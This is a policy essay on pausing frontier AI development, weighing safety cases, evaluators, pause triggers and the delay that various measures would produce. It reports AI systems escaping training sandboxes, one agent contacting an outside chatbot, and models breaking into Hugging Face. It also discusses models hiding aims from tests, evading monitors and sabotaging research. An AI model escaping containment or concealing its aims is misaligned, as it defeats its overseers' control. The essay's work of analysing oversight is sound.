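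Developers want a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and Anthropic asks this of Claude in the document that describes Claude's intended character. One way to check is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work. An undeployed superintelligence would have very few such records. A few months of useful work would give its builders evidence that staged tests cannot provide, which is a good reason to give it limited, closely monitored work during the pause.

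### Safety cases

No single test can establish that a superintelligence is safe, so somebody has to weigh many pieces of evidence together. To do this, developers have begun to borrow the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. It breaks the overall claim into smaller ones, with evidence for each, so that a critic can find the weakest. Anthropic's eight claims are an early example.

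The words "for a given use" matter for a short pause because the builders might be able to make a good case for letting a system work on drug candidates in isolation long before they could make one for connecting it to the internet. They could then extend its use step by step as the evidence improved, instead of relying on a single decision.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, applies safety cases to training. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) can continue. It calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that aviation's standards will be hard to match, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

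*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜, describes how the review works. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run at once if someone finds a new problem, such as a security hole, that could invalidate the case.

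These rules are sensible, and the dissenting report is especially useful because people who have worked on a system for months find it hard to imagine how it might fail. But everyone with a veto works for a company that stands to lose money and its lead if they use it.

### Who should judge the case

Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments require developers to engage external evaluators. According to the news site The Decoder, each developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. The plan also includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. This is better than letting a company choose its own evaluator, though an evaluator whose income comes from the industry may still hesitate to anger it.

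The government could also do the evaluations itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, notes that there are only about five frontier companies and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch. Under the framework, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, would evaluate each model before release. But a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would have little force unless the agency had enough staff and tools. A pause with a fixed end date would have the same weakness. If the evaluators run out of time, the lack of a result should count as a reason to wait.

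Outside evaluators often see a nearly finished model for a short time, with whatever access the company allows. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company, with access like that of its employees. Amodei wants a law to require embedded evaluators. Anthropic has voluntarily committed to the practice and has begun working with some of them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the industry.

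An evaluator inside the company could read internal incident reports, see results that aren't in the system card and ask the engineers what worries them. Evaluators who had followed a system through training would also save time at the start of a pause, when Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest. But they would spend every day among people who hope for a launch, and might come to hope for one too. They would be more credible if someone other than the company paid them, and if they could publish their conclusions without its permission.

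### Can anyone make a convincing case?

Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, "even in theory". Without an agreed method, the people writing and reviewing safety cases would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, and their conclusions would be confusing and controversial. Westover expects that the tests would often fail to give clear evidence of danger even when the danger was high, and that reviewers would give in to strong pressure to carry on. Companies would then continue as before "with a stamp of approval". Loose standards would also make it easy for a regulator to favour one company over another.

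Westover would object even to a perfect method of identifying dangerous deployments. Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for it, before its developer deploys it. Developers also should not wait until the last moment to stop, because stopping may take longer than expected. Rivals would find a promise to stop later hard to believe, and waiting leaves little time to reach an agreement with them. Westover therefore wants the law to restrict AI research now, and the time used to develop a proper science of risk assessment.

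Mowshowitz is more hopeful about safety cases. Of the AI Futures Project's four options for slowing AI development in the United States, he was most interested in requiring safety cases, though he thought this would be harder to implement than the others. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He seems to want a requirement much tougher than the arguments companies now write for themselves. OpenAI defends its guidelines more modestly, as a first version that will improve with use.

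A supporter of safety cases could also use Westover's argument to defend them. If nobody can make a convincing case for a dangerous system, then a rule that requires one will keep the system from launching, as intended. Westover accepts that such a rule might even hold development back for too long. So the disagreement is largely about whether reviewers would dare to reject a weak case when billions of dollars depended on their decision. They are more likely to reject it if the burden of proof is on the company, because then they don't have to prove that the system is dangerous.

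Westover's objections to safety cases are stronger when the cases are used to decide when to slow down than when they are used to decide when a pause should end, because a company that carries on until its case fails may stop too late. Westover also wants risk assessment to inform the pace of development, and thinks governments should judge that pace partly by the danger of deploying particular models. Anyone who assessed that danger carefully would have to set out their claims and the evidence for them, which amounts to writing a safety case.

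### What should end the pause, and what should extend it

The builders should write down the conditions for ending a pause before they see any results. They will be most tempted to lower the standard when the system is ready and has nearly met it.

So far, companies have described the work they plan to do more clearly than the results they need. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, lists securing its research environments, expanding the monitoring of its models' reasoning and advancing alignment research. A company could do all this and still not know whether its system was safe. Under OpenAI's November proposal for limits on capability, laboratories would first check how well people can monitor a model, but the company did not say what would count as a pass (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

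The pause should end when independent reviewers accept the case for full deployment, no serious failure remains unexplained, and the estimated risk is low enough that further waiting would do more harm than good. In Bostrom's model of a late pause, the risk has to fall to about 8% when safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk each year. Passing three tests would leave the average risk slightly too high, at 9.1%, and passing a fourth would lower it to 7.3%. If another test is due soon, the builders should wait a little longer than this threshold implies, because the result might change their decision.

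Someone who counts future generations might want to wait until the risk is as low as 0.14%. Passing Bostrom's tests could never show by itself that a system is that safe, because the safest of his seven systems has a risk of 1%. Getting from 1% to 0.14% would take further safety work and much better tests.

Extending the pause makes sense when the results are mixed or safety work is still lowering the risk quickly. After one pass and one failure, for example, the average in Bostrom's example is back at 50%. The builders should also extend the pause if the safeguards fail, if testers manage to steal the weights or if the monitors miss something they should have caught. They can usually fix such faults without changing the system, and then repeat the check. Each extension should come with a plan of work and a date for the next decision, because waiting without either has all the drawbacks of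 a pause and few of its benefits.

Evidence of hidden aims is more serious, and the builders should retrain any system that shows it. Training the system only until it passes the test that caught it might remove the aim, but it might also teach the system to hide the aim, and the builders could not tell which had happened by using the same test. They would need to find out what in the original training produced the aim, and check the new version with tests kept out of the retraining. The count of clean trials should restart from zero, because 3,000 good results from the old version prove little about the new one.

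If retrained versions keep failing in the same way, the training method is probably at fault rather than any one version. The builders should then stop extending the pause a few months at a time and look for a different way to build the system.

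## When the pause should begin

In Bostrom's models of a late pause, the pause begins on the day AGI exists. Real builders would have to recognise that day, and AGI would probably be the latest in a long series of systems, each somewhat better than the last. Builders could stop too early and study the wrong system, or stop too late, when the harm may already have happened.

### Why the moment is hard to find

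AI improves in uneven steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Anyone who had planned a pause by assuming that pretraining would keep improving slowly would have expected the next big advance much too late.

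Release dates are a poor guide to when a pause should begin, because companies use models internally first. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best result in a chart of pretraining that Anthropic published in December belonged to a system only its own staff were using. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was also an unreleased prototype. A pause that began just before a public launch could come months after the model had started doing research for the company.

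It is also very hard to predict which abilities the next improvement will bring. OpenAI's chart of its pretraining progress marks where its models gained various abilities, and Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

### Too early and too late

Bostrom thinks safety work before AGI is slow because researchers don't yet have the system they need to study. This makes an early pause wasteful if people will accept only a limited delay. Suppose companies and governments would accept one year in total, the risk, p, is 20%, and work before AGI removes 5% of that risk each year. If they use up the year before AGI exists, p falls to 19%. If they save it until AGI arrives, p falls to about 11.4% at Bostrom's faster rates.

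In one version of his model, the builders can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, and hurrying is often the best choice. In one case AGI would normally take five years, but they do best to speed up and launch after 1.3 years, including some time spent studying the finished system. This result depends partly on the high death rate he assumes. At the actual number of daily deaths, even a month's delay before AGI would do slightly more good than harm if p were 20%.

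The main loss from an early pause is probably goodwill. People who have stopped once, at some expense, and seen nothing alarming will be harder to persuade to stop again.

Westover is more worried about stopping too late, and compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake early, in case the brakes are weaker than expected. An AI company's model can also do damage before the company reaches the edge, while staff are using it internally or after a thief has copied it. A pause with no set date may also surprise other companies and governments.

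Westover admits that developing AI a little further before pausing has some merit. More capable models might help companies secure their systems, which could make a pause at that point safer than one now. But this works only if the models become useful for defence before they become dangerous and nobody steals them in the meantime.

Stopping too late is usually a worse mistake than stopping too early. If p is 20%, the first month of work on the finished system lowers it, at Bostrom's rates, by about thirty times the amount needed to offset a month's deaths. The builders would therefore still save lives on balance if, to be sure of catching the right model, they also had to pause for a month over each of twenty harmless ones and learned nothing from those pauses. Everyone would lose patience long before then, so a sensible compromise is a trigger that goes off early and at first leads only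 to a short stop for investigation.

### Tests, indexes and other triggers

The most direct trigger is a test of whether a model can help someone do serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one such test, in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological weapons attack. Testers compare how often novices succeed with and without access to the model. Several companies have said which abilities would oblige them to add safeguards or stop.

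These tests cover only the threats somebody thought to test for, and the tests that need human volunteers are slow. The funder Open Philanthropy adds that researchers don't yet understand how many abilities grow with scale, or how much a model will gain from improvements made after pretraining, such as better tools and prompts. A model could therefore pass a test in March and become dangerous in June without further training.

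Another possible trigger is the share of AI research that AI does, which bears directly on how close a company is to recursive self-improvement. But companies have no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has surveyed its employees about how much its models speed up their work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish basic details about the survey, including what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

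Even an accurate estimate of the share of research done by AI would be hard to interpret. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research could go ten times as fast as before. At 99%, it could go a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come in the last few percentage points, where a survey is least likely to detect the difference.

A general capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Single benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results. An index can replace such tests with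 harder ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two.

An index ranks models well, but nobody knows which score marks the start of serious danger. The score can also fail to reveal a model that is dangerous in one area, since a model with exceptional hacking skills and ordinary abilities elsewhere may get an ordinary score. And a company learns the score only once it has a model good enough to take the tests.

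Measuring computing power avoids that last problem, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a 2023 American executive order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Better algorithms have since made the measure less reliable. Faisal reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had guessed much higher.

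### How perplexity works

OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any later training. Suppose a text continues with four word pieces, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 80%, 50%, 25% and 10%. Its loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

(0.22 + 0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15.

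Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely pieces. A better model might give the same four pieces probabilities of 90%, 60%, 40% and 30%. Its loss would be 0.68 and its perplexity about 2.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. This seemingly small improvement compounds because it applies to every piece of text the model predicts. Over a passage of 100 pieces, the later model would give the correct text about ten billion times as much probability as GPT-3.5 would.

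Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor, so they should track prediction quality. Prediction quality also has practical advantages as a trigger for the pause. Companies can measure it before they train a model to act on its own, and it changes smoothly, whereas many benchmarks jump or reach a ceiling. OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training, so that its models can't score well through memorisation.

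### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

On 30 November Altman and Brockman based a proposal on this measure, which they call the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin says the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Laboratories would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of the models reached an agreed milestone.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, read OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the pair also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But a limit cannot stop anyone unless it has a number, and Pachocki seemed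 to agree that a definite limit is needed when he said in an interview published a week later, "We must establish a stopping point."

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but doubts that it can serve as a limit on its own. His best evidence is a comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

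| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't show up in the loss. A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

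Kaplan concludes that a model can probably do at least as much as its loss suggests, and may be able to do more. A very low loss could therefore be a good reason to pause, but a high loss is not a reason to continue.

He also expects companies to work around the limit. If they could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions another of Anthropic's worries, that laboratories held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods and have a large improvement ready when the limit moved.

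Laboratories cannot compare their losses with one another either, because each uses its own test data and its own way of cutting text into pieces. In the example above, the first model gave the whole text a probability of 1% and had a loss of 1.15. If another laboratory's software cut the same text into three longer pieces, a model that gave it the same probability would have a loss of about 1.5. A limit that applied to all laboratories would need a shared test, which they would have to keep out of their training data.

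Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check the results. These triggers are better than a single limit because a company could not escape all of them by moving effort from one stage of training to another. But the plan would have the faults of each measure, and someone would still have to choose the numbers at which companies must stop. Adding perplexity as a fourth measure would do little harm and give an earlier warning than the other three.

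Wherever the companies set a limit, they need to leave a margin for the progress that continues until they stop. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If a complete stop took four months after a limit was crossed, the loss would fall by a further 0.007 at the old rate. At the new rate it would fall by 0.052, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI took its measurements explains the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that the test data are limited. If the acceleration is real, the same stopping time now requires a margin about seven times as large as it did in 2025.

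### What the companies had promised

In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders sent Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg a letter quoting their companies' earlier promises to stop under certain conditions. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the letter.

- Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures.
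- Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing a frontier model that had reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk.
- OpenAI said in 2025 that if a model reached a "critical" level of capability, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place.

Sanders argued that it was time to pause. He cited the Hugging Face break-in, similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta had reported, and researchers' recent use of AI to create new viruses. *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his warning that the Senate would act if the companies did not.

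OpenAI had partly conceded the point a few days earlier. It slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had a critical ability to launch cyberattacks, according to 鲍, in *美参议员桑德斯致信OpenAI、Anthropic和Meta*. It also locked the model down and took extra precautions, but Altman still planned to release it soon. Anthropic answered that it could overcome such risks by monitoring its test systems more closely and doing more alignment research. None of the three companies halted development altogether.

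The companies could say that they had kept their word, because each promise applies only if the model is dangerous and the company cannot make it safe enough. Sanders had good evidence of the danger, but the companies could always answer that their safeguards were adequate or soon would be. Each company judges both conditions itself, so an outsider can hardly ever prove that it has broken its promise.

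The promises also had exceptions. Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February 2026, six months before Sanders quoted the old one. In the new version, it promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These exceptions make sense for a company that fears losing to a more reckless rival, but they are most likely to apply in a close race, when a pause would be most useful.

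OpenAI's framework also shows how a trigger can come too late. One of its signs of critical self-improvement was AI making a generation's progress in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. By the time OpenAI had confirmed this, it would have built several more generations of models. The framework offered an earlier sign, an AI agent better than any human research scientist, but people could argue for months about whether a given model qualified.

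So far, accidents have done more than thresholds to make OpenAI pause. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The danger an accident reveals is hard to dismiss, and a small accident can be a useful warning, but the first serious one may not be small.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would avoid some of this guesswork. It would apply to every model that advanced the frontier, so a company would not need to predict which one was dangerous. The company would still need a measure of which models counted as an advance, but a mistake would matter less because another wait would follow the next model.

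## Which work stops, and how much delay that produces

How far a six-week pause sets AI back depends on which work stops. The options range from postponing one training run to stopping all work on more capable systems. If a company postpones training its next model while its researchers keep improving their methods, the model it eventually trains will be better than the one it would have trained six weeks earlier, and the company will make up most of the lost time.

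The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay for several of these options, using a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. On 1 December, Lifland published the figures for a training delay and waiting periods. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) had given a rougher estimate for a cap on computing power.

| What the company does | Assumed terms | Estimated delay |
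|---|---|---|
| Postpones one pretraining run by six weeks | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| Waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research | Throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
| Waits 60 to 90 days | From January 2027, for every improvement | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for office work |
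| Uses at most 15% of its computing power for capability research | From January 2027 | About a year, for the intelligence explosion |

Takeoff is the period in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research. AI research is fully automated once an AI matches the best human researchers at it, so that companies no longer need people to do it. The intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that might follow.

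### How the model works

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), progress comes from research effort. This is the rate at which a company can run experiments, multiplied by its "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort raises software efficiency, S, which is how much a company gets out of each unit of computing power:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort.

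The higher β is, the harder each further improvement is to find. The next model's "effective compute" is S multiplied by the computing power used to train it. A model with more effective compute writes code faster and has better research taste, so research effort rises and S improves faster still.

In this loop, AI first takes over all of a company's coding, then matches the research taste of the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without people. In the last stage, progress can keep accelerating even without more chips if each doubling of effective compute brings more than β doublings of research taste. At Lifland's settings, the chance of this is 38%.

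Each restriction weakens a different part of the loop. A cap on research chips reduces the number of experiments, while a waiting period stops researchers from using a new model's better coding and research taste. Postponing one pretraining run has very little effect because most of the research continues.

The estimates are very uncertain. They are medians of wide distributions, and the model's designers could base only some of its 33 parameters on data and guessed the rest. When they rebuilt the model in 2025, their median date for full automation of coding became three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. At Lifland's settings, the model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of full coding automation, but he raised this to 60% in his own forecast.

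METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only eight parameters, and its median run has AI doing more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. This somewhat supports the idea that AI will speed up its own development, but it doesn't support any particular figure in the table. The delays are probably more reliable than the dates, because each delay is the difference between two versions of the same forecast, and many errors would affect both.

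### Postponing a training run

When a company postpones the pretraining of a large model, its engineers can still improve existing models through reinforcement learning. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models suggests how much this can achieve: o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss. Researchers can also keep testing better methods for the postponed run. Lifland thinks that two to three days is a slight underestimate of the delay.

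The main benefit of the postponement is that the company can prepare for the new model before it exists. Nobody can steal weights that the company hasn't produced yet, and a bad training method is easier to correct before a long training run than after it. The postponement does not protect against models already in use.

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, though no accident prompted the delay. Lotz reports that the company would postpone the run further if necessary. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair as a description of the training schedule, but Lifland estimates that the company gives up only a few days of progress. The delay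 therefore looks like a sensible precaution, and it will have been worthwhile if the weights are much harder to steal by January.

In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic was giving up even that much, since it might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. That move may well slow the company more than postponing the run does, because it directly reduces the effort going into capability research.

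### A waiting period before AI research

During a waiting period, a company may test and sell its new model, but its researchers must keep using an older model to develop the next one. Amodei calls this "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The wait gives testers time to find a hidden flaw before the model can pass it on to its successor. The AI Futures Project adds that the wait also delays when AI becomes able to sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

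A wait of 60 days might cause a delay of more or less than 60 days. Suppose, for example, that developing each new model takes 60 days at today's speed, and that each model doubles the speed of research once researchers are allowed to use it.

| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a 60-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 60 | Day 60 | None |
| Second | Day 90 | Day 120 | 30 days |
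| Third | Day 105 | Day 150 | 45 days |
| Fourth | Day 113 | Day 180 | 67 days |
| Eighth | Day 120 | Day 225 | 105 days |

The rule has no effect on the first model and delays the second by only 30 days, because researchers carry on at their old speed in the meantime. The delay then grows, since each late model delays the ones after it. If all research stopped during every wait, the eighth model would be 420 days late instead of 105.

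The full model behaves similarly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because research continues with an already deployed model that is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two that he hopes to use for safety. Their figures fit well with Lifland's, as expected, since both used the same model.

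A four-month delay would still be worthwhile. If safety work halves a 20% risk each year, it lowers the risk by about four percentage points in 126 days, and a cut of less than 0.3 points would be enough to offset the deaths during the delay. But a 60-day rule would probably achieve less than this. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, and he calls these assumptions generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements.

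Lifland wants a longer period. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested allowing companies to use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Another version of the rule is a freeze, under which companies may not do AI research with any model above a set level of capability, whatever the model's age.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. The company calls this an experiment, and no incident prompted it. Lifland considers the promise "non-negligible" and likes that the company will get some practice. He estimates a delay of two to four weeks, assuming the wait stays in force throughout takeoff, but Anthropic could drop the experiment at any time.

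### Holding back a release

If a company holds back a release, its staff can still use the new model but the public cannot. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, with no fixed end date.

Holding back a release is a good way to stop outsiders from misusing a model, and it makes it harder for competitors to train on the model's answers. But it gives little protection against a misaligned model, because the model can still write code and run experiments on the company's internal systems. Researchers outside the company also have less chance to notice problems.

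A release hold may not slow capability research at all. It might even speed it up for a while, if the company runs more experiments on the chips it would have used to serve customers. Lost revenue would eventually leave less money for research, but a company with plenty of cash could keep up its research for months before that mattered. A release hold meant to slow development should therefore include a waiting period or a limit on research chips.

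### Capping the computing power for research

A cap on computing power slows the work that the other measures do not affect. Larsen and Dean would count toward the cap any job that makes models more capable, including experiments on algorithms and data, training, and the internal use of AI for either. Work that helps both capability and safety would also count, but serving customers would not, unless the company trains on their conversations.

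They illustrate the idea with a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 19% for customers and only 4% for other research. A 15% cap would take away more than three-quarters of the chips it uses to make its models more capable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that gives a rough idea of the effect:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

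If labour stayed the same, progress would fall to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52% of its former speed, so a year's work would take nearly two years. If AI agents did all the labour and needed the same chips, labour would fall as well, and progress could drop to 23% of its former speed. Tadepalli argues that growing research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that AI accounts for less than half of it. If so, that is a reason to favour rules that restrict research compute.

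But 15% of a growing total also grows. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months. If a company's total computing power grew as quickly, 15% of it would equal the original 64% after about 19 months. Capability research would then have as much computing power as it had before the cap, though still far less than it would have had without one. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the amount constant.

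Larsen and Dean do not think the year they expect to gain would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and describes using both as ideal. The cap slows research immediately, and the waiting period becomes more useful as AI takes over the research.

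Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits of this kind are fairly easy to game. A company could describe an experiment as safety research when its main purpose was to improve the next model. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposed in August that perhaps 70% of computing power be reserved for customers and 25% for safety research, and that companies be required to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Companies would be reluctant to disguise valuable capability research as safety research if their competitors could read it. Auditors would still need to check how the chips were being used.

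The company also has to decide what to do with the chips that a cap frees. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways to give safety research more computing power, taking it from capability research or taking it from customers. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but in Gan's baseline it still lowers a 75% probability of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% probability to 14%, if the company does most of the safety work early. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

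On those numbers, the extra safety research matters far more than the delay. This surprising result depends on how much safety knowledge additional chips can produce. Automated agents have used chips well when working on measurable failures, but they may do much worse where no benchmark exists. If safety research depends more on human judgement and long experiments, researchers will need the extra time more than the extra chips.

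### Stopping all of it

A government could enforce the AI Futures Project's simplest option, a temporary pause on improving any frontier model, by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. People could keep using existing products. Researchers could still think and write, but they would have no chips for experiments.

A rule that strict would also stop most safety research, leaving little of Bostrom's windfall. In a pause at the end of development, the builders need chips to study the finished system, so a sensible rule would exempt that work. Reviewers would again have to decide what counts as safety research, but approving a short list of projects would be easier than classifying everything a company does.

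A complete stop protects against more dangers than the other measures, because it prevents both new models and better methods. The delay it produces also comes closest to the length of the pause. It does nothing about models already deployed, so companies would still have to monitor them.

Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants companies to slow down for "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a company can do more good by building it carefully than by leaving it to others. He and Lifland disagree much less sharply about a halt of a few weeks at one company. Amodei has now ordered such a halt for one kind of work.

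### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI halted parts of its work in July, August and September. The July halt followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which Altman said had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios. OpenAI then began to strengthen its test environments. The article does not give the length of the July halt.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused some work and slowed down its next model, Astra, because the model might have critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, it announced a pause in frontier training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety. According to Axios, the pause applied to some reinforcement learning and lasted two weeks. OpenAI cited the July break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the pause.

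By 1 September, further tests had convinced the company that Astra did have critical abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company required stronger safeguards before releasing it. The slowdown served the purpose of a pause by giving OpenAI time to confirm its suspicion and act on it.

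The company's security work was less successful. On 20 September, an agent got round the network restrictions of its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades after the July break-in had been insufficient. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also stopped running them with tools, but kept ChatGPT and the service for outside developers open, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

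Monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the September escape, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI then blocked the escape route in two independent layers of its defences. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more alignment training. The model's delay may be longer than the 11-day halt, because the company also lost whatever progress the abandoned run had made.

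Anthropic carried out a smaller pause of its own after its models reached real outside systems during security tests. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reports that the company paused non-essential training, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams.

These cases show that a large AI company can stop its most advanced training for a week or two while still serving its customers. They are weaker evidence about a pause of several months, because investors and staff knew that OpenAI would soon restart, and its competitors had little time to benefit.

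### What accumulates during a pause

Chips and methods can accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. This is called an overhang, and critics of pauses worry that it would make the restart dangerous.

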